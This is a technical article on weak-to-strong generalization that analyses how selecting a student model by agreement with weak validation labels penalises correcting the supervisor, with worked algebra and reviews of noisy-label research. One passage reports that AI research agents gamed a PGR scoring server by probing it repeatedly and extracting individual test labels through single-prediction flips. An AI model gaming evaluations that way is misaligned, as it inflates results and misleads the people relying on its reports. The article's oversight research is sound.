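# Choosing a weakly supervised model by its agreement with held-out weak labels, and how far this favours copying the supervisor

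## Choosing a trained student when only weak labels are available

In weak-to-strong learning, a capable model (the student) is trained on labels from a less capable model (the weak supervisor). Some of these weak labels are wrong, and the correct labels are called the ground truth. Researchers use this setup to study a problem they expect with future AI systems, when people will have to supervise models whose work they cannot fully check and will give them some wrong answers as training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, introduced the experiment, with a small model in place of the human and a larger one as the student.

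Training produces many candidate students, because each run saves several versions of the model, called checkpoints, and each change of learning rate or loss function requires another run. Developers ordinarily choose among the candidates by comparing them on held-out examples with correct labels. Someone supervising a model more capable than themselves has no such examples, and the obvious substitute is a held-out set labelled by the supervisor. How well this works depends on what kind of mistakes the student has learned.

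### The experiment and its yardstick

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small pretrained language model on ground truth (fine-tuning continues a model's training on one particular task) and had it label examples it had never seen. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those weak labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy of the larger model on ground truth. The performance of that second copy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do with correct labels.

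The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task: 22 language datasets converted into yes-or-no questions, chess puzzles in which the model has to find the best move, and reward modelling, in which the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. A large pretrained model may already represent these tasks well, so the hope was that even flawed labels would be enough to bring that ability out. The worry was that the student would instead learn to predict the supervisor's answers, including its mistakes.

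To measure where a student lands between these outcomes, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have if all its labels had been right. In one of their side experiments, on image classification, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which got 56.6% of the test images right. The student was a classifier on top of DINO ViT-B/8, a vision model that had learned from images without labels, and it reached 64.2%. Trained on ground truth labels instead, the same student reached 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, a PGR of about 0.415.

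PGR can be misleading because it depends on the ceiling as well as on the student. In the same experiment, a smaller student got only 60.7% right but had a higher PGR, 0.578, because its ceiling was 63.7%. PGR also becomes erratic when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow. In a test on Amazon reviews in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the supervisor scored 69.74% and the ceiling 71.33%. One student scored 66.29%, about 3.5 points below its supervisor, which gave it a PGR of roughly −2.2. Neither problem affects the choice among students that share a supervisor and a ceiling, since the most accurate student also has the highest PGR. However, the person choosing cannot compute accuracy or PGR, because both require ground truth.

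### Four sets of examples and one rule

A complete experiment needs four separate sets of examples. The open-source research group EleutherAI, which repeated the language experiments with public models, lists them explicitly:

| Set | Labels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor training set | Ground truth | Teaches the weak supervisor the task |
| Student training set | Weak | Trains the student |
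| Validation set | Weak | Decides when to stop training the student |
| Test set | Ground truth | Measures supervisor, student and ceiling |

The separation between the first two sets matters because a supervisor that labelled its own training examples would largely repeat the correct answers it had learned, and its labels would overstate its ability. For this reason, Burns and colleagues split each language dataset in half, training the supervisor on one half and using it to label the other. They kept examples that shared a question or a premise in the same half.

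The usual selection rule works on the third set. Any trained student in the comparison, whether a checkpoint from one run or the result of different settings, is a candidate. The agreement criterion is the rule of keeping the candidate that matches the supervisor most closely on held-out data, and it goes as follows:

1. The supervisor, its own training finished, labels the student training set and the validation set.
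2. The researcher trains students on the first of these, with whatever settings are under comparison, and saves checkpoints along the way.
3. Each candidate answers the validation examples, which it did not see in training.
4. The researcher scores each candidate against the weak labels. The simplest score is the fraction of examples on which the two answers match.
5. The candidate with the highest score stays. If the candidates are successive checkpoints of one run, this amounts to early stopping: training ends, or the researcher goes back, at the point where the match was closest.

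The researcher uses ground truth only after choosing a student, to evaluate that student on the test set. Outside research, this evaluation would be impossible.

Choosing the student that agrees most with held-out weak labels rules out failed runs, such as one whose learning rate was so high that the student learned nothing and matches the weak labels at about chance level. It is harder to decide when to stop a run that is going well. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a theoretical paper, proves that in a simplified setting with abundant data, a student can pass through an early phase in which it fits every correct weak label in the training set and no incorrect ones. The proof does not cover further training, but in the accompanying experiments performance often got worse after this phase and levelled off near or below the supervisor's accuracy. Early stopping is not strictly required in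 the paper's finite-sample setting, so the risk of training too long depends on the amount of data and on the task.

### Who selects this way

Burns and colleagues used the agreement criterion in only some of their experiments. On the language datasets, they trained students for two epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and stopped early based on accuracy against the weak labels of a held-out validation set. They used the same criterion when they kept the models frozen and trained only a linear classifier on top. For chess and reward modelling, they did no early stopping and used the final models, after five epochs for chess and one for reward modelling. The paper's analysis of how often students repeat their supervisors' errors on the language tasks also describes students trained without early stopping.

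Burns and colleagues tuned their methods' settings on only 8 of the 22 language datasets and only on models smaller than the full GPT-4. They also acknowledge that they checked student performance against ground truth many times while developing the methods. So although they used weak labels to decide when to stop a language run, correct labels helped them decide which methods to keep. This matters most for their best-known method, an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for keeping its own confident predictions even where the weak labels contradict them. The weight on that term determines how freely the student may depart from its supervisor, and they set it to 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others. Someone with only weak labels would have to choose this weight some other way.

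EleutherAI followed the rule more consistently. Its supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B and its student was Llama 3 8B, both openly available language models. The team trained the student for up to three epochs, with early stopping based on ROC AUC against the supervisor's predictions on the validation set. ROC AUC measures how reliably the student's scores rank the examples that the supervisor marks positive above those it marks negative. It is less sensitive than accuracy to the student's threshold for answering yes, but it still measures agreement with the supervisor. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets where the models had room to differ. Students selected by this rule can therefore outperform their supervisors, but the result doesn't show whether the rule passed over a better checkpoint.

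Later papers are less uniform, and some omit which labels they used for selection. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, which tests students on data unlike the supervisor's training data, chose the learning rate and number of training iterations by grid search on validation loss. For its image tasks, it used 70% of the new data to train the student, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Its experimental section does not specify whether the validation labels are the supervisor's or the true ones. If they are the supervisor's, this is the agreement criterion with a loss in place of a match rate, but if they are true, the paper used information that its own scenario rules out.

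*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) largely avoids choosing among trained students. It uses the data split of Burns and colleagues and the default settings of OpenAI's public code, with two epochs of training and the same method settings in every experiment. This fixed recipe involves no selection that could favour copying the supervisor, but it can easily stop training at the wrong time. Papers also differ in what they call a "validation set". In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), it is the data that the supervisor labels and the student trains on, and the three-step procedure includes no further set for choosing among students.

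Some recent work selects directly on ground truth. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents the task of raising PGR on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents could not see the labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get a PGR score back. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23; the agents reached 0.97. Agents tried many random seeds, kept the model that scored best and used it to train the next one, and some worked out individual test labels by flipping a single prediction and watching the score. Wen and colleagues concede that their test set was in effect a validation set. They also tried the methods on other tasks. According to Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics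 and 0.47 on coding but brought no statistically significant gain in a trial with a production model. These results are much weaker evidence about which student a person without the answers would have kept than about how much a method can achieve when somebody can check the answers.

The paper that founded the field and a careful replication both use the agreement criterion as their stated rule for language tasks. This makes it the natural default, but it is far from universal, and nobody appears to have counted how many papers follow each practice. A similar practice exists in the neighbouring field of weakly supervised learning, which trains models on incomplete or unreliable labels of many kinds. One benchmark in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) splits its weakly labelled data into training and validation parts, tries 20 random configurations per split, keeps the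 checkpoint that does best on the validation part and reports its accuracy on ordinary labels. Researchers in that field also study the selection criteria themselves, and the 2026 work proposes its own for scoring models on weak validation data.

### Memorised examples and learned errors

Machine-learning practitioners hold out a validation set mainly to detect overfitting. In weak-to-strong learning, overfitting refers to two different failures, and the validation set detects only one of them.

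Suppose a supervisor marks answers to science questions as right or wrong, and tends to accept any answer that repeats words from the question. A student that memorises ties each label to incidental features of its training question, so it reproduces nearly all of its training labels, including the wrong ones. The validation questions lack those features, so the student matches the supervisor much less often on them. A researcher who selects by validation agreement will therefore choose an earlier checkpoint or another setting.

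A second student learns the supervisor's habit of accepting answers that repeat the question's words, and applies it to questions it has never seen. The same supervisor labelled the validation set, so where the habit produced a wrong label, the student makes the same mistake, called a copied error. The match rate is high on both the training and validation sets, with no gap between them to suggest a problem, so only correct labels would expose it. A student that answered those questions correctly would disagree with the validation labels and score lower.

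EleutherAI also distinguishes imitating the supervisor from overfitting to individual data points, and gives a PGR of 0 to a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, including its errors. Burns and colleagues describe a limiting case in which a student that fits the weak labels, given unlimited training data, would imitate its supervisor perfectly and so have a PGR of 0. This student would get a perfect score on the agreement criterion without memorising anything. More data, the standard remedy for memorisation, brings a student closer to this outcome.

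There is some evidence that the second failure happens in practice. Burns and colleagues found that in reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, accuracy on ground truth often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. The student sees each example only once in that epoch, so it should have little chance to benefit from memorising. Several comparisons in the dataset can come from the same dialogue, which leaves a little room for memorising. Still, their explanation is the most natural one, that the students were learning the supervisor's errors as a general pattern.

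EleutherAI used weak predictions to decide when to stop training each of its students, but its researchers call for a different kind of validation set. They argue that even when a model happens to generalise in the desired direction, someone has to verify that it did, which takes a ground-truth signal more reliable than naive human supervision.

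## How the agreement score treats a student that corrects its supervisor

An override, where the student is right and its supervisor is wrong, lowers the student's agreement score. For tasks with two possible answers, a few lines of algebra give the exact size of this penalty and show when it leads a researcher to choose the wrong student.

### Four outcomes for each item

Let $p$ be the supervisor's accuracy on the validation items. Let $s$ be the student's accuracy on the items where the supervisor is right, and $r$ its accuracy on the items where the supervisor is wrong. Every item then has one of four outcomes:

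| Supervisor | Student | Share of items | Adds to accuracy | Adds to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | $ps$ | Yes | Yes |
| Right | Wrong (needless mistake) | $p(1-s)$ | No | No |
| Wrong | Right (override) | $(1-p)r$ | Yes | No |
| Wrong | Wrong (copied error) | $(1-p)(1-r)$ | No | Yes |

With only two answers available, a student that is wrong on the same item as its supervisor must have given the same answer, so the last row always adds to agreement. Summing the rows gives

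$$\text{accuracy} = ps + (1-p)r$$

$$\text{agreement} = ps + (1-p)(1-r)$$

$$\text{accuracy} - \text{agreement} = (1-p)(2r-1)$$

Items with correct labels contribute $ps$ to both agreement and accuracy, so the two scores differ only because of items with wrong labels. Agreement overstates accuracy if the student gets fewer than half of those items right, and understates it if the student gets more than half right.

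Suppose that further training changes the student's answer on one item. If the student had copied the supervisor's error and now answers correctly, it gains one correct answer and loses one match with the supervisor. If the student and supervisor were both correct and the student now answers wrongly, it loses one correct answer and one match. A researcher with only weak labels sees the same loss of one match in both cases.

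A student's accuracy exceeds its supervisor's by the number of overrides minus the number of needless mistakes, divided by the number of items. Its rate of disagreement with the supervisor is the sum of these two counts, divided by the number of items. The researcher wants to know the difference between the counts, but can calculate only their sum from the weak labels.

### When the criterion picks the worse candidate

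Take two candidates with the same supervisor. Write $x$ for the difference between them in $ps$, and $y$ for the difference in $(1-p)r$. Their accuracies differ by $x + y$ and their agreement scores by $x - y$. These have opposite signs exactly when $y$ is larger than $x$ in absolute size:

$$(1-p)\,|r_1 - r_2| > p\,|s_1 - s_2|$$

So the agreement criterion ranks two candidates in the wrong order when they differ more in their number of overrides than in their number of needless mistakes. The candidate with more overrides is then always more accurate, but the researcher rejects it.

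Consider 1,000 validation items and a supervisor that is right on 700 of them, with a strong ceiling of 90%. A researcher has three candidates:

| Candidate | $s$ | $r$ | Right where supervisor is right (of 700) | Overrides (of 300) | Accuracy | Agreement | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 665 | 120 | 78.5% | 84.5% | 0.425 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.20 | 679 | 60 | 73.9% | 91.9% | 0.195 |
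| C | 0.90 | 0.40 | 630 | 120 | 75.0% | 81.0% | 0.250 |

Candidate A has 60 more overrides than B and makes 14 more needless mistakes. It is therefore right on 46 more items but matches the supervisor on 74 fewer, so the researcher chooses B and gives up more than half of the performance gap that A would have recovered. The criterion ranks A and C correctly because they have the same number of overrides and differ only in needless mistakes, so A leads by 35 items in both accuracy and agreement. When choosing among all three, the researcher picks B, the least accurate.

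A more accurate student would have had an even lower agreement score. A student at the 90% ceiling is right on 200 more items than its supervisor, so it must disagree with the supervisor on at least 200 items, and its agreement can't exceed 80%. All three candidates, including C, score higher than that. Each percentage point by which a student beats its supervisor lowers its highest possible agreement score by one point. A perfect copy of the supervisor scores 100%, while a student with no errors scores only $p$, here 70%.

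The early-stopped student in *From Linear to Nonlinear* comes close to this last extreme. If it also disagreed with every wrong label and agreed with every correct one on held-out items, its agreement would be exactly $p$. A later checkpoint that had learned a few of the supervisor's errors and made no other mistakes would be less accurate but score higher, so a researcher selecting by agreement would choose it over the early-stopped student.

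A single agreement score is also a poor guide to a student's accuracy. Candidate A scored 84.5%, so it disagreed with the supervisor on 155 items. Its accuracy would have been 85.5% if it had been right on all 155, and 54.5% if the supervisor had been.

### What measured agreement implies

In their language experiments, Burns and colleagues measured agreement separately on test items where the supervisor was right and on those where it was wrong. For a two-answer task, these rates are $s$ and $1-r$. The auxiliary confidence loss lowered overall agreement considerably, mainly because students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, so it raised $r$ much more than it changed $s$. The agreement criterion wrongly penalises this kind of change. A researcher who had only weak labels and used agreement to set the weight on the confidence term would tend to set it to zero.

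In a handful of the settings where the confidence loss worked best, the student's agreement with the weak labels fell below its accuracy on ground truth. By the identity, this happens only if $r$ is above one half, so these students must have corrected most of their supervisors' errors.

Students that Burns and colleagues trained without the extra term behaved more like candidate B. Their agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy $p$, which Burns and colleagues read as a sign of copying. Agreement is greater than $p$ exactly when copied errors outnumber needless mistakes. Candidate A's agreement is also above $p$, with 180 copied errors and 35 needless mistakes, yet it recovers over 40% of the gap. Agreement above $p$ therefore shows that a student copies some errors, but not that it fails to improve on its supervisor.

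Larger students agreed less with their supervisors, and less with the supervisors' errors in particular, but they were generally more accurate on the language tasks. Choosing by agreement among students of different sizes would therefore also push the researcher toward smaller and usually worse ones.

### When the order survives

The criterion does no harm to the ranking if a student's chance of being right doesn't depend on whether its supervisor was. In that case $s$ and $r$ both equal the student's accuracy $a$, and agreement becomes

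$$\text{agreement} = pa + (1-p)(1-a) = (1-p) + (2p-1)a$$

This is a straight line in $a$. If the supervisor is better than chance, $2p-1$ is positive, so a more accurate student scores higher. At $p = 0.5$ the line is flat and every student scores 50%.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses the first expression as the agreement to expect by chance between two models whose errors are unrelated. By this formula, two such models that are each 90% accurate agree on 82% of two-answer items. The paper starts from a measure called error consistency, which divides the agreement above this chance level by the largest possible excess. It is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for complete agreement. In the worked example, it is about 0.60 for candidate A, 0.80 for B and 0.53 for C, so all three are far from the harmless case of 0. Error consistency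 can't replace the agreement criterion, because computing it requires the student's accuracy, and choosing the candidate with the lowest value would select C.

Even in the harmless case, weak labels make the comparison harder, because they multiply every difference in accuracy by $2p-1$. With a supervisor that is right 70% of the time, this factor is 0.4, so a 5-point lead in accuracy becomes a 2-point lead in agreement. The random variation in the comparison stays about the same, because the two candidates differ on the same items whichever labels the researcher uses, and exactly one candidate matches the label on each of those items. Since random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of items, the researcher needs about $1/0.4^2 = 6.25$ times as many items as with true labels to be equally sure which candidate is more accurate.

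For example, suppose that two students give different answers on 10% of items and one is 5 points more accurate. With correct labels, about 160 items would put the gap at two standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the random variation in a measured difference). With weak labels from the 70% supervisor it would take about 1,000. The requirement rises steeply as the supervisor gets closer to chance:

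| Supervisor accuracy | Factor on differences | Validation items needed, relative to correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 70% | 0.4 | 6.25 times |
| 60% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 55% | 0.1 | 100 times |

More weak labels solve this problem and are easy to collect, but they don't help with candidates A and B, whose agreement scores would only get closer to 84.5% and 91.9% as the validation set grew.

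A common argument for tolerating wrong validation labels is that all candidates are scored against the same ones. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can predict and control how efficiently code runs, makes this argument about its own labels, for which it cites an error rate of 16%. A shared wrong label lowers all the scores together, so its effect largely cancels when one score is subtracted from another. In a simulation, treating the label errors as independent for each model overstated the uncertainty of the difference between scores by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0.

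The argument is correct about random variation, but the effects of the wrong labels cancel only if the candidates do equally well on the wrongly labelled items. A and C have the same $r$, so the effects cancel exactly, leaving a 35-item lead on either score. B's $r$ differs from A's, and the same 300 wrong labels add 60 matches to B's lead. Students in weak-to-strong learning are especially likely to differ in $r$, since they train on labels with the same kinds of errors as the validation set and can learn those errors to different degrees.

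### More than two possible answers

In chess or image classification, a student can be wrong in a different way from its supervisor. Let $c$ be the share of the supervisor's errors that the student copies. On the remaining share, $1-r-c$, it gives some third answer that is also wrong. Then

$$\text{agreement} = ps + (1-p)c$$

$$\text{accuracy} - \text{agreement} = (1-p)(r-c)$$

A third answer and an override both count as disagreement, although only the override is correct. Suppose that candidate A had a rival with the same 665 correct answers and the same 120 overrides, but with third answers in place of 120 of A's 180 copied errors. The rival would be equally accurate, but its agreement would be 12 points lower, at 72.5%. With several classes, then, the criterion can also score equally accurate students differently depending on which wrong answers they give.

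The harmless case carries over if the student's errors are unrelated to the supervisor's and the wrong answers of both are spread evenly over the available options. For $K$ options, the factor on differences in accuracy becomes

$$p - \frac{1-p}{K-1}$$

which is $2p-1$ when $K$ is 2. With ten options and a 70% supervisor it is 0.67 instead of 0.4, because two unrelated errors now rarely coincide. Having more options therefore makes the shrinkage milder.

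One experiment tests both when the formula holds and when it fails. In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021) trained two image classifiers on photographs in ten classes after making 40% of the training and validation labels wrong. The first classifier used co-teaching, in which two networks help each other filter out examples that look mislabelled. The second started from self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without labels, and was deliberately given weaker safeguards against overfitting.

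In one version the errors were symmetric, meaning they were unrelated to what was in the picture. The co-teaching classifier had a true accuracy of 73.32% but scored only 45.19% against the noisy labels. The formula for unrelated errors gives 45.18%, so the size of this underestimate was predictable.

In the other version the errors depended on the picture, as a real labeller's would. Here the self-supervised classifier scored 46.50% on the noisy labels and the co-teaching classifier 45.93%, but their true accuracies were 65.76% and 69.91%. Choosing by the noisy score would have lost about 4 points of accuracy. By the identity, the reversal came from the mislabelled images, where the share that the co-teaching classifier got right exceeded the share on which it copied the wrong label by about 60 percentage points, compared with about 48 for the self-supervised classifier.

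The noisy scores varied by only 0.10 to 0.13 points between repetitions, so the wrong order wasn't due to chance in sampling. However, Bernhardt and colleagues expected the second classifier to do worse on this kind of noise, and they generated the errors from disagreements among human labellers rather than from a weaker model. The experiment shows that the reversal can happen with realistic errors, but not how often it does. Correcting the labels of the most suspicious 10% of validation images left the two classifiers practically tied, and correcting 20% gave the better one a lead of 0.6 points.

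Real labelling errors in ImageNet, a well-known benchmark of labelled photographs, show the same split between correctly and wrongly labelled items. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for these errors and had people confirm them. They then compared 34 published classifiers on the 1,428 images for which reviewers had agreed on a different label. NASNet-large matched the original wrong label on 19.6% of these images and the corrected label on 66.3%. The much smaller ResNet-18 matched the wrong label on 6.5% and the corrected label on 82.4%. On these images, correcting the labels moved NASNet-large from 1st place to 29th and ResNet-18 from 34th to 1st.

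The ranking over the whole test set hardly changed, as the misranking rule predicts, because these images made up only about 2.9% of the total. A 16-point difference in $r$ on 2.9% of items changes overall accuracy by less than half a point, which is too little to outweigh large differences elsewhere. With a supervisor that is wrong 30% of the time, the same difference in $r$ would change overall accuracy by nearly 5 points. Northcutt and colleagues found the candidate errors with the help of a ResNet-50 model, so the collection leans toward errors that a network of that type could detect. This may favour the smaller ResNet and exaggerate the effect.

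When the supervisor is a language model marking answers as right or wrong, it can also rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without giving the judges the solutions. They measured the answering models' accuracy separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. As judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correct on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 67%. On the multiple-choice versions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct got 51%.

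This is a single pair, and the order on free-text questions might differ somewhat from the order on multiple choice. The broader result is firmer. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. The judged models hadn't trained on the judge's labels, so the agreement score can favour a candidate that shares the supervisor's mistakes even if it didn't learn them from the supervisor.

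### Predictions on a numerical scale

Some students predict a number, such as a rating, and their developers score them by the average squared difference from the label. (A supervisor that reports probabilities also supplies numbers, and these carry information about its confidence as well.) For each item, let $e_S$ be the student's error, its prediction minus the true value, and $e_W$ the supervisor's error. The true value cancels when one prediction is subtracted from the other, so the student's misfit, its squared difference from the weak labels, is

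$$\mathbb{E}[(e_S - e_W)^2] = \mathbb{E}[e_S^2] + \mathbb{E}[e_W^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[e_S e_W]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over items. The first term on the right is the student's true error. The second is the supervisor's own error, which is the same for all candidates and can't affect the choice. The third is the inner product of the two errors. It is large when the student tends to be wrong in the same direction as the supervisor, and it lowers the misfit. Lower misfit means closer agreement, so a student gains by sharing its supervisor's errors.

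Suppose an item's true value is 0 and the supervisor's label is 2. A student that predicts 0 has no true error and a misfit of 4. A student that predicts 1 has a true error of 1 and a misfit of 1, and a student that predicts 2 has a true error of 4 and no misfit. As the prediction moves from the true value to the supervisor's label, the misfit falls and the true error rises.

Selecting by misfit is also harmless here if the inner product is the same for every candidate. The last two terms then cancel when candidates are compared, so differences in misfit equal differences in true error, without the factor that shrinks them in classification.

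The difficulty is that weak labels alone can't establish whether this condition holds. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study the choice between students trained on different supervisors or mixtures of supervisors, using squared loss and linear learning methods. They split the difference between two students' true errors into a part that anyone can compute from the predictions and a part that depends on the truth:

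$$R_1 - R_2 = \mathbb{E}[f_1^2] - \mathbb{E}[f_2^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[t\,(f_1 - f_2)]$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the true errors of the students, $f_1$ and $f_2$ their predictions, and $t$ the true value.

Li and Cai then construct a case in which the unknown part determines which student is better. Each item consists of three independent coin flips, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. One supervisor predicts $2u+z+v$ and the other $-2u+z-v$. The student can represent only $u$ and $z$, so it learns $2u+z$ from the first supervisor and $-2u+z$ from the second. The true value is either $\tfrac12u+v$ or its negative. In the first case the two students' true errors are 4.25 and 8.25, and in the second case these figures swap. The items, the weak labels and both students are identical in the two cases, and each student's misfit to its own supervisor is 1.

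No procedure that uses only this information can choose correctly in both cases, however many unlabelled items it has. For two given students, the only missing quantity is the average of the true value multiplied by the difference between their predictions, which can be estimated from a sample of correct labels. In the setting that Li and Cai study, the number of correct labels needed to choose well depends on the geometry of the differences between the candidate students, not on the size of the student's internal representation. With k supervisors, these differences span at most k − 1 dimensions.

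## The view that weak labels are a reliable validation set

Li and Cai put no limits on how a supervisor's errors relate to the truth, which let them construct two cases that can't be distinguished with any number of weak labels. Research on learning with noisy labels does set such limits. It deals with training data that contain wrong labels, for example from crowd workers or web searches, and researchers often have to choose models without a clean validation set. Some argue that they don't need one because, if the errors are of the right kind, the model that matches the largest number of noisy labels is also the most accurate one, or nearly so.

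### Errors that depend only on the class

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, set out to justify this practice mathematically. They assume class-dependent noise, in which the chance of a wrong label depends on an item's true class and on nothing else about the item. A table of probabilities, called a transition matrix, then describes the noise completely. One of their experiments uses this matrix for two classes:

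| True class | Labelled 0 | Labelled 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

An item of class 0 gets the wrong label 30% of the time, whether it is easy or difficult. Chen and colleagues also assume that the correct label has the largest probability in each row. This requirement is mild when there are several classes, since a row of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 meets it even though 60% of its labels are wrong.

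Their Theorem 1 covers the case where the candidates include a classifier that is right on every item. That classifier's expected agreement with the noisy labels is $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong labels, and every other classifier's is lower. With the matrix above and equally common classes, $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, so the maximum expected agreement is 75%. Also by the theorem, as a classifier's agreement approaches the maximum, its accuracy approaches 100%.

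The proof is short. Let $\pi_i$ be the share of items in class $i$, $T_{ij}$ the probability that an item of class $i$ gets the label $j$, and $C_{ij}$ the probability that the classifier answers $j$ on such an item. Within a class, the label doesn't depend on the item, so it can't be related to the classifier's answer either, and the two probabilities multiply:

$$\text{agreement} = \sum_i \pi_i \sum_j T_{ij}\, C_{ij}$$

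The inner sum is an average of row $i$ of the matrix, weighted by how often the classifier gives each answer. It is largest when all the weight is on the largest entry in the row, which by assumption is the correct label. Any other answer loses something:

$$(1-\varepsilon) - \text{agreement} = \sum_{i \neq j} \pi_i\, C_{ij}\,(T_{ii} - T_{ij})$$

In the example, each mistake on class 0 loses 0.4 matches on average, and each mistake on class 1 loses 0.6. Dividing the lost agreement by the smaller of these amounts gives an upper limit on the error rate. A classifier that matches 73% of the labels is 2 points below the maximum, so it is wrong on at most 2/0.4 = 5% of items.

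Under these assumptions, the student still loses a match each time it overrides a weak label. But it can't distinguish the items in a class that have wrong labels from those that have correct ones, so it can't repeat only the errors. If it copies a wrong label on one item, it also gives that wrong answer on similar items with correct labels, which are the majority.

Chen and colleagues also calculate how many noisy labels a researcher needs. By their Theorem 3, if a classifier's agreement on $n$ held-out noisy labels is $\hat{A}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its expected agreement is no lower than

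$$\hat{A} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 labels and $\delta = 0.01$, the margin is 4.8 percentage points. The bound covers a single classifier chosen before anyone looks at the validation labels. A researcher who keeps the best of 100 candidates has to allow for the chance that its score is partly luck. Applying the same inequality to all 100 at once gives a margin of 6.8 points with 1,000 labels and 2.1 points with 10,000. Since weak labels are easy to collect in large numbers, sampling error isn't a serious obstacle, even after allowing for the shrinkage factor from the previous section.

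Their experiments support the theory. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they replaced 40% of the training labels with random wrong ones and set aside 5,000 of the noisy examples for validation. With an ordinary loss function, the final model was 74.18% accurate, and the checkpoint with the highest noisy validation accuracy was 90.09% accurate. When they instead confused similar classes, such as deer and horses, with a probability of 40%, selection raised accuracy from 79.47% to 89.07%. They also tested Clothing1M, a million images with real labelling errors. The model selected on 14,000 clean labels was 68.99% accurate, and the one selected on 14,000 noisy labels was 69.12% accurate.

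### Stopping early on noisy labels

Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, tested the rule more widely. They stopped training after ten epochs without an improvement in noisy validation accuracy and went back to the best checkpoint. This is the agreement criterion applied to a single run, except that the labels come from a different source.

They used ten noisy datasets, built from standard image collections, and six loss functions. Some of the noise was symmetric, with every wrong label equally likely. In other datasets, labels moved between particular pairs or groups of classes, or the noise also varied with the image. For each of the 60 combinations they compared noisy early stopping with stopping on clean labels and with training for a fixed number of epochs. The table gives test accuracy on correct labels for some of the datasets, all with cross-entropy,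 the usual loss for classification:

| Dataset and noise | Stopped on noisy labels | Stopped on clean labels | No early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 80% symmetric | 88.43% | 88.34% | 34.18% |
| FashionMNIST, 60% symmetric | 83.21% | 82.96% | 49.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% between similar classes | 83.59% | 83.59% | 84.49% |
| MNIST digits, 30%, varying with the image | 97.41% | 97.45% | 92.79% |

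Noisy stopping beat clean stopping, or matched it to within the variation between runs, in 93% of the combinations, and it beat training without early stopping in 75%. The second figure is lower partly because, on the dataset in the third row, both stopping rules did worse than full training with all six loss functions. Stopping on clean labels didn't help there either, so the cause is probably the ten-epoch limit, which may have ended training before a later improvement.

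Toner and Storkey call noise class-preserving if, for every input, the most likely noisy label is also the most likely correct one. They prove that when such noise is also symmetric and has the same rate for every input, noisy and true error follow the straight-line relation from the previous section, so any set of candidates has the same order under both. They also prove that no other kind of noise guarantees this for all candidates and all data.

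Class preservation also mattered in practice. As the noise rate on MNIST increased, stopping on noisy labels did about as well as stopping on clean labels up to a rate of 33%, where this type of noise stops being class-preserving. Above that rate, the results diverged immediately.

### Perfect classifiers and imperfect candidates

Someone choosing a student rarely has a perfect candidate. Theorem 1 describes the top of the ranking and leaves open the order of everything below it, even when all its assumptions hold. Take 1,000 items, 500 of each class, with the transition matrix above:

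| Student | Mistakes on class 0 | Mistakes on class 1 | Accuracy | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 100 | 0 | 90% | 71.0% |
| E | 0 | 80 | 92% | 70.2% |

Student E is more accurate, but its mistakes fall on the class where each one lowers agreement more, so the researcher would choose D. Here each mistake lowers expected agreement by between 0.4 and 0.6, so the student with the highest expected agreement can make at most 1.5 times as many mistakes as the best candidate.

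With more classes, errors can differ further in how much they reduce agreement with the weak labels. Toner and Storkey describe a case in which, for every input, the noisy label is the correct class with probability 0.6, a second class with probability 0.35 and a third with probability 0.05. Two classifiers are both right 60% of the time, but one always errs toward the second class and matches 50% of the noisy labels, while the other always errs toward the third and matches 38%. By the same arithmetic, the classifier that errs toward the third class could improve to 70% accuracy and still match only 43.5%.

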